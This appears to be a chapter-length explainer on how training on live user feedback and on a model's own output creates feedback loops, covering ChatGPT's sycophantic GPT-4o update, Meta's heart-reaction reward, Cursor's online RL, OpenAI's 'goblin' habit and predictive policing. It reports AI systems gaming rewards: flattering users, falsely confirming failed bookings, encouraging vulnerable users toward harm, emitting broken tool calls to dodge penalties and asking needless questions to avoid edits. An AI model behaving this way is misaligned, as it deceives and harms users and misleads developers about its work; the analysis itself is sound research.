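A trait can also spread when the reward is exact and training uses fresh answers at every step. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a hint from another person, which was sometimes wrong. When the hints were right 75% or 90% of the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in two of three runs. At 50%, this happened in one of three runs. When the hints were right 25% of the time or less, or training included no hints, wrong hints had almost no effect.

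Questions with wrong hints did not correct the habit, even though following those hints earned no reward. The method learns from differences in reward between eight answers to the same question. Once all eight follow the hint, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that question.

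## Training on live user reactions

A company with a popular AI product can get fresh judgements from its users without hiring raters. Users react to the current model all day by pressing a thumbs-up button, complaining, or keeping what the model wrote. OpenAI gave such reactions more influence over ChatGPT in April 2025, and withdrew the resulting model within days because it flattered people. The developers of Cursor, a coding tool, report better results from training on reactions, though they first had to fix two faults in how they turned reactions into rewards.

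### ChatGPT's thumbs up and down

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted mixture of rewards for qualities such as correctness and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The update also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users who received the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they worried mostly about tone and style, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because the users in the A/B test had liked it.

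The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users posted many examples on social media (Fortune, 2025). By Sunday OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

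In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As an invented example, suppose the primary reward takes one point off a flattering answer and the user reward adds two. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers an answer's combined reward by 0.4 points, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the reward by 0.2 points. At a pressure of 5, training with the first mixture cuts the odds of flattery to about a seventh, while training with the second multiplies them by 2.7. Collecting more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would give a more precise estimate of the two points in the user reward, but wouldn't show how to set the weights.

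The A/B test is good evidence that more ratings of the same kind would not have revealed the fault, because it was in effect a fresh batch of feedback on the new model's own answers. If the reward had only overrated unfamiliar answers, as in the earlier example of padded 1,000-word answers, users would have liked them less than the reward predicted. Instead, they seemed to like them. The test also used the thumbs data as one of its measures, so it shared any bias in the new reward. Testing with ten times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident of the same favourable result.

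A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also rates a single reply, so it can miss reactions that develop over many replies, as when a user enjoys one extravagant compliment but is tired of them by the twentieth. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

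Users quickly exposed the problem in posts, where they could explain what was wrong and show that it kept happening, but the training didn't use those posts.

### Heart reactions at Meta

OpenAI had to reconstruct the effect of its new reward afterwards, whereas *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar effect directly. The researchers fitted a reward model to "Love" reactions, the heart symbols that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. They then added its score, at different weights, to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions of the chatbot on randomly assigned users, with at least a million prompts per version.

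| Weight on the Love score | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (baseline) | None (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The Love reward model predicted user reactions well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the rate of Love reactions in live use across ten earlier chatbot versions. Training on it made replies more cheerful and roughly halved the number of follow-up questions. When the Love reward had its highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had not finished. Han and colleagues say helpfulness was maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score, although that score came from another reward model and not from people.

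The goodbyes and the loss of helpfulness probably need different remedies. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, mostly because users tend to leave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. Fresh feedback might well correct the reward for goodbyes, because users have little reason to leave a heart when the model says goodbye too early. But if people really do give more hearts to cheerful replies than to useful ones, training on fresh hearts will still reward cheerfulness.

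The rule for turning hearts into labels also loses information. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, and the rule labeled all the others as failures, so a satisfied user who didn't react counted the same as an angry one.

### What simulated users taught a chatbot

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on the approval of simulated users. Every round used fresh feedback, because the latest policy talked with users played by another language model, which also rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the policy directly on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, without a separate reward model.

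In one setting, users asked the assistant to book something such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. New ratings could not correct this lie because users rated the conversation before they could find out, much like the raters who read only an installation log. The assistant had started with ordinary safety training, but harmful behaviour appeared across the experiment's settings within a few rounds.

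In another setting, users told a chatbot acting as their therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the policy learned to encourage those users and give everyone else proper advice.

The policy could learn a separate way of answering the vulnerable 2% of users because its input included how each user described themselves. If every user had got the same answer, the other 98% would have outvoted them. Suppose 200 of 10,000 users are vulnerable and encouragement raises their approval from 30% to 90%. That adds 120 thumbs up, or 1.2 points of overall approval. The other 9,800 users have no complaint, so an A/B test would record a small improvement.

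A policy trained with paid raters usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Live users reveal a good deal about themselves in the conversations they rate, which can let a policy learn tricks that work on particular kinds of users.

Williams and colleagues also tried having an AI judge remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing in conventional safety data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. Even without the safety data, those tests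 often missed the harm. In the version with 2% vulnerable users, the trained model's scores matched the original's.

The researchers built these settings so that harmful replies would earn approval, and they call one of the settings unrealistic. They also assumed the 2% share of users rather than measuring it, so the results can't be used to estimate how often live training produces manipulation. The results do show that if a few users reward harmful answers and the policy can recognise those users, repeated rounds of fresh feedback can make the policy worse for them.

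### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor began as a code editor, but most of its business now comes from an AI agent that reads files, runs commands and edits programs. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product became Grok Build at the end of November (Bonifacic, 2026).

The company first trained on live reactions with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

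0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A policy trained on this reward should therefore show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher in relative terms. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users presumably accepted about as many suggestions as before and had far fewer bad ones to reject.

Cursor then applied the approach to Composer, the model behind its agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes a cycle that can deliver a new version every five hours.

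1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor turns their reactions into rewards.
2. Training adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more common.
3. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, to catch anything that has become worse.
4. If the results are good, users receive the new version and the cycle starts again.

The speed keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. The training method uses the policy's actions and the rewards that followed to calculate which small change to the policy would raise the average reward. That calculation is valid only for the policy that took those actions. Suppose Composer often makes a careless kind of edit, users complain, and an update stops it. Further training on the old complaints would keep pushing against that edit and might discourage useful edits that resemble it. Jackson and colleagues give this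 kind of overshooting as a reason to avoid old data.

Cursor A/B tested the results on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so the reliability of such small gains is hard to judge. The first two measures are also close to the reactions that Cursor trains on, which is the same weakness as in OpenAI's A/B test. Still, a kept edit is better evidence than a thumbs up, because a programmer who keeps bad code has to deal with the problems it causes.

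### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Cursor's agent, Composer, acts through *tool calls*, formatted commands that open a file or run a program. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never earned a negative reward.

Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1, and the agent has a 30% chance of succeeding. An honest attempt then earns −0.4 on average, so training makes attempts at such tasks rarer. It doesn't make broken calls rarer, because Cursor discarded those examples, so broken calls replace the attempts. More interactions would not have helped, since Cursor would have discarded the broken calls in those too. Users may well have complained about the broken calls, but Cursor discarded the complaints along with the examples.

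Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also loses 1 point, the honest attempt at −0.4 becomes the better choice.

The second fault led Composer to ask too many clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it didn't write, and it learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit. Some of these questions were presumably useful, since a good agent should check what an ambiguous request means. But because of a quirk in the reward, Composer always benefited from asking more of them, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall while monitoring the agent and changed the reward function to stop it.

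One possible repair is a small penalty for each question. With the same 1-point rewards for edits and no penalty, asking has a higher expected reward than editing whenever the edit's chance of success is below 50%. A 0.2-point penalty lowers that threshold to 40%. Setting the penalty requires judging how much an unnecessary question bothers people, which varies from person to person. *Recursive Model Improvement* (Robinson, 2026) says that Cursor has since built tests for when an agent should ask and when it should trust the user's instruction.

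Tab's reward also gave zero for doing nothing, which was sensible because a programmer loses little when no suggestion appears. But an agent that avoids editing leaves the requested work undone, so zero was the wrong reward for it. Fresh reactions scored by the same rule could not have revealed this error.

The fault could even have improved one of Cursor's measures, the share of edits that users keep. Suppose 70% of tasks are easy, and users keep 90% of the edits for easy tasks but only 40% for hard ones. An agent that attempts every task has 75% of its edits kept. An agent that answers every hard request with a question has 90% kept, but does less work. A developer who tracks only this measure would mistake the change for an improvement.

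### Whether real users expose the fault

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing what the developer intended. Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a policy more ways to do this, since it can exploit flaws anywhere between the user's reaction and the final reward. But they argue that hacks are harder to sustain, because real users want their work done and object when it isn't. Each attempted hack then becomes a "bug report" that helps Cursor improve the training.

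Simulated tasks lack the protection of real users who can complain about bad results. In a post on Composer 2.5, Cursor acknowledges that training on large numbers of artificial programming tasks can lead to unexpected reward hacking. Robinson describes models that raised their scores on coding tests by finding old solutions in a project's history or online, since copied solutions also pass the tests.

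Composer's two faults support a weaker version of the argument. Live use gave Cursor the evidence it needed, but user reactions did not correct the faults by themselves. Cursor caught the drop in edits through monitoring, and engineers had to rewrite the rules. Jackson and colleagues also argue, correctly, that a higher reward must mean a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but in both cases the reward had failed to do so.

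The argument works best for mistakes that users run into quickly. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explain that Cursor judges its agent's work in live tests by measuring what fraction of the agent's code remains after fixed intervals and by having a language model read the user's next messages. Moving on to another feature counts as a strong sign of success, and pasting in an error report counts as a sign of failure. If new code crashes, both measures are likely to reflect it within the hour or so that users usually take to respond.

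The same measures would record a success if the code worked but contained a security hole that nobody discovered for a year, because the user wouldn't know there was anything to object to. ChatGPT's flattery was easier to see, but enough users approved of it for the measures to record a success. A false booking confirmation combines the two problems, because the user doesn't know it is false and is pleased with it, then becomes angry on learning at the airport that there is no booking.

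### Harm that arrives after the reward

Measuring user reactions too early can reverse a ranking, even when users eventually notice every problem. Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug quickly or carefully. After one day, users have kept 95% of the quick fixes but only 90% of the careful ones, which change more code. Over the next three months, 30% of the kept quick fixes and 5% of the kept careful ones cause trouble, and users replace them. That leaves 66.5% of the quick fixes and 85.5% of the careful ones. A reward measured after one day is higher for quick fixes, and each fresh batch of one-day feedback repeats that ranking.

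Cursor could wait three months before assigning the reward, but at one version every five hours, it could release about 430 versions in that time. The reward would then be based on a policy that users had stopped using long ago, which is the problem the short cycle was meant to solve. Cursor could instead train a model to predict the three-month result from early signs and use the prediction as the reward, but that would bring back a learned reward and its extrapolation errors. It would be simpler to keep the fast reward, check it against late results every few months, and change the reward rule whenever the two conflict.

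Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, so that users respond every few hours or less often and judge a finished piece of work. That feedback should be more informative than a reaction to a single edit, but it would still come before most of the problems in the quick-fix example appear.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with anything users come to regret, such as flattery that grows tiresome, but not with things that are bad for them and that they remain happy with. When OpenAI later retired GPT-4o, some users were so attached to it that they tried to keep a version running themselves (Fortune, 2026). They were not defending the April update, which had lasted only days, and many may have had good reasons. But a developer could not tell from their loyalty whether the model had been good for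 them.

Return visits are ambiguous in the same way, because people come back to a chatbot that helps them and also to one they depend on. Meta chose hearts partly because they were associated with continued use. When a new user's rate of heart reactions on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. Han and colleagues add that long-term signals such as continued use are much harder to predict from individual replies, so they are also difficult to use as a reward.

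OpenAI's other changes rely less on user approval. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and to treat problems with behaviour or personality as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Under that rule, the testers who thought the April model felt slightly off could have blocked its launch even though users were giving it a thumbs up.

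## Systems that shape their own next data

Live reactions reinforce a flattering answer only if users approve of it. Other training data can carry a mistake forward without anyone's approval, for example when developers train a model on text an earlier version wrote, or when a system's decisions determine where people collect new evidence.

### ChatGPT's goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" suggested including those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), these increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

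The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the instructions for one, "Nerdy", told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in ChatGPT's other responses.

The instruction to be playful explained only part of this. OpenAI compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with the words. Training may have led the reward to favor the words as well as the playfulness, much as other reward models scored a trait as if it were quality.

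OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt. But as creature words became more common with the prompt, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI describes a five-step loop.

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
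4. Developers reuse some of these answers as examples for fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

The fourth step makes the mistake harder to correct because fine-tuning teaches a model to copy the whole example, including words that had nothing to do with why developers kept it. Correcting the reward model afterwards does not remove those words from the examples. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". During its investigation, it also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as overused, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

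OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, which reduced mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training data containing them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It was never released with a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when Nerdy responses were excluded. OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reported.

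An invented example shows why OpenAI needed to change both the reward and the data. Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention goblins, and reward training triples that share to 3%. Half of the next model's fine-tuning examples come from this model and half from people who never mention goblins. The next model starts at 1.5%, so the habit grows by half with each generation. If the developer removes the reward but keeps reusing answers, the habit halves each time. Filtering goblin mentions out of the examples removes the habit at once, but if the reward stays, it can rebuild the habit from any mentions the filter misses.

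How much each step contributed in ChatGPT is unclear, because OpenAI did not report training a version without the reused answers, and GPT-5.5 may also have trained on the faulty reward for a time. Ordinary fresh comparisons might not have caught the habit. OpenAI said a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so a rater judging one answer would have had little reason to mark it down.

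*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines why a habit learned under one prompt spreads to others. Two small open models were fine-tuned on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. Habits stayed more confined when the training prompt moved the model's internal activity further from its default state (the correlations were 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models).

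They also trained the model to give the same responses under a playful prompt as under no prompt, before teaching it a habit under the playful prompt. This reduced the gap in goblin rate between the playful prompt and other prompts from 61.9 to 51.3 points, and the gap in sycophancy from 26.0 to 5.6. A personality that differs little from the ordinary assistant may therefore be poor at stopping a habit from spreading to other prompts, though OpenAI's models are far larger than the ones in this experiment.

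### Patrols that follow old records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, and police send patrols to those places. Officers then record incidents only where they patrol. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this loop with an urn of coloured balls. In their model, one officer covers two regions, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every one in B.

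1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the region of that colour.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the region's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

Suppose the true rates are equal but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. The next recorded incident has a 60% chance of coming from A, so the expected number of red balls after it is 60.6 out of 101, which is still 60%. The same calculation applies to every later record, so the expected share stays at 60%, although the correct share is 50%. The new records appear to confirm the old ones because 60% of the patrols went to A.

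In any single run, the share drifts by chance and then settles. Ensign and colleagues use the known result that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting counts. With starting counts of 60 and 40, its standard deviation is about 5 points, so A ends up with half the patrols or fewer only about 2% of the time. Starting with 600 and 400 records reduces the standard deviation to 1.5 points. A larger set of skewed records therefore makes the error more persistent.

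If the crime rates differ even slightly, the loop eventually sends every patrol to the region with more crime. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get 52% of the patrols, but its share approaches 100%. The counts for A and B grow like bank accounts with slightly different interest rates, where the account with the higher rate eventually holds almost all the money.

From the 60:40 start, and ignoring chance, B would catch up only once A had about 3,500 records. With one patrol a day, that would take well over a century, and until then most patrols would go to the region with less crime.

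The larger the difference between two areas' incident rates, the sooner patrols concentrate in the area with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated drug incidents of 3.69 and 2.82 a day. The first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share in the urn model moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

Reports from residents can remove most of the distortion, though not all of it, because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. If the reports are accurate and count as much as the officers' own records, the paper's formula gives the first Oakland area 60% of the patrols, close to the correct 56.7%. If the reports have only a tenth of the total weight, the area's share is 78%.

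Ensign and colleagues correct the rest by discarding some of the officers' records. If 60% of patrols go to A, police keep each incident found there with 40% probability and each one found in B with 60% probability. With equal crime rates, both regions then gain records at the same rate, because 0.6 × 0.4 equals 0.4 × 0.6. The urn gradually moves to an even split.

Police can instead keep every record and divide its weight by the chance of a patrol in that region. A record from A would count as 1/0.6, or 1.67, and one from B as 1/0.4, or 2.5. Survey statisticians use the same method when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. In the simulations, the discarding rule brought the urn close to the correct shares. It also worked when applied to the records fed to PredPol, a commercial forecasting system, with no change to the software. PredPol's forecasts remained noisy, however.

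The correction accounts for where officers patrol, but not for differences in what they record. If officers in A write down twice as many incidents for the same behaviour, A will still get two-thirds of the patrols after reweighting. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers find crime at its true rate and acknowledge that their solution may fail otherwise. The correction also requires some patrols in every region, since reweighting can't recover incidents from a region that nobody visits.

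Preference comparisons avoid part of this problem. A comparison records which of two answers was preferred, so an answer doesn't gain credit just because the policy writes it often. Fine-tuning on a model's own answers lacks this protection, because it trains the model to match how often words appear in those answers.

### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of models that change the data they learn from. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A *stable point* is a model that stays the same when developers retrain it on the data it produces.

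They prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable point if:

sensitivity × smoothness / curvature < 1

Sensitivity measures how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. Smoothness limits how quickly the slope of the training loss can change, and curvature measures how sharply the loss must rise away from its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most the ratio of sensitivity times smoothness to curvature. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its initial value.

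If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predictions of 0 and 1 forever. A traffic forecast can fail in a similar way if every driver follows it to the same empty road.

The policing example with equal crime rates is on the boundary. A's share of the new records equals its share of the patrols. Retraining on those records leaves the patrols unchanged, so any split, right or wrong, is stable.

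Even a unique stable point need not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With illustrative numbers, the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the model predicts 50%, and each extra percentage point in the prediction raises the true chance by 0.2 percentage points. The stable prediction is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time.

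A prediction of 83.3% has a lower average squared error than the stable prediction of 75% (0.1833 compared with 0.1875). It overstates the true chance, which it raises to 76.7%, but it makes the coin more predictable. Repeated retraining from there would lower the prediction first to 76.7% and eventually to 75%. Under further assumptions about the loss, the paper proves that stable and best models are close together when the model has little influence on its data.

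"Best" here means only the lowest prediction error. A bank could make its predictions more accurate by charging borrowers who might not repay so much that they were certain to default, which would harm those borrowers.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers models that strongly influence their own data. Suppose clicks depend 90% on how a platform's model ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality. Each retrained prediction is then 0.9 times the previous prediction plus 0.1 times the quality. The error shrinks by a tenth each round, so about 10% of it remains after 22 rounds. Hardt shows that when a model's influence is stronger still, developers can make retraining settle by penalising or rescaling large predictions, but retraining then recovers only the ranking of the items, not their true values.

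Hardt uses the term *stable signal* for the part of the data that does not depend on the model. In the policing example, accurate reports from residents provide a stable signal. A lasting preference for flattery would be one too.

The same mathematics applies to a language model trained on a mixture of new human text and its own output. If 90% of each new training set comes from the latest model, a tenth of the remaining error disappears each round. If the whole training set comes from the latest model, the model on average neither improves nor gets worse.

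Keeping all the old output makes correction far slower. When each round's new data is 10% human text, halving the error takes seven more rounds if the developer keeps only the latest mixture, but about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed if the developer adds each mixture to a growing collection. Keeping old data helped in the earlier four-round simulation because that data consisted of comparisons with correct labels, whereas old model output preserves the old model's tendencies.

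### Preference training as a loop

Wolf and colleagues point out that repeated RLHF fits this theory, because the reward model shapes the policy that generates the next answers to be compared. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) work out the conditions under which training converges for a method that, like DPO, trains the policy directly on comparisons. The method raises the probability of each answer according to its average win rate against the answers in the sample.

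Three settings matter. The first is the optimisation pressure. The second is the share of the sample that comes from the current policy instead of a fixed source. The third is how closely the reference policy, from which training measures KL divergence, follows the current policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for the latest version. Training settles if:

reference tracking + pressure × on-policy share × preference strength / 2 < 1

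Preference strength is a single number, the spectral norm of the table of win rates after subtracting 50% from each. If raters prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, the strength is 0.35. With a fixed reference and only on-policy samples, training is certain to settle at pressures below 5.8. Above 8.7, a policy that starts near an even mixture of the three answers moves around that mixture without settling. These pressures multiply win rates instead of Bradley-Terry scores, so they can't be compared with the pressures in earlier examples.

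A clear ranking causes a different problem. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, the policy starts with an even split, and the pressure is 5.

| How closely the reference follows the policy | Final share of answer A |
|---|---|
| Fixed (0) | 62% |
| Mostly follows (0.9) | 99.3% |
| Always the latest policy (1) | 100% |

Fresh comparisons show the same 60:40 split in every round. The second row is also a stable point, so further retraining would not bring answer B back.

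Chen and colleagues tested both effects on preferences built from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings of responses. They took four responses to a prompt, compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality, and calculated how the probabilities of the four responses would change over 3,000 rounds of training. They did not train a language model. Closer reference tracking and higher pressure led to more oscillation in the 118 cases with cycles and less variety in the 4,924 with a consistent ranking. Switching the quality from pair to pair makes cycles more likely, so raters may produce them even less often than these counts suggest.

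### Users who change too

In these theories, users' preferences stay fixed, but people may come to like what a model shows them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which users pick their favourite outputs, developers train the next model on those picks, and users' preferences move towards the new model's average output. If developers train only on the picks, any kind of output can come to dominate if it starts with a large enough advantage. Users giving fresh feedback would then be satisfied partly because their tastes had moved to match the model.

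In an experiment with an image model and simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of generated images showing aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. But the users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so most of the shift must have come from repeatedly selecting what users already liked. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of changing tastes.

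When 90% of each training set was real images spread evenly over ten categories, the model's output stayed close to an even mixture from either start. Wei and colleagues also prove that enough outside data leads to a single stable point. With the experiment's settings, their proof applies only if less than one part in ten billion of the training data comes from the model, although 10% worked in practice.

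The choice of outside data also mattered. The goal was to keep each of four categories at or above 8% of the output. When an even mixture of real images made up half of the training data, the four categories each had only 5.9% to 7.7%. A mixture chosen to protect those categories kept all four above 8% while making up only a third of the training data, at about the same estimated cost.

Developers may also train on the output of other companies' models, whose users want different things. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that learn from each other's output. With enough real data, both models stabilise. But training one model on a larger share of human-selected output can make it serve its own users worse, because this also changes the other model, whose output the first model then trains on.
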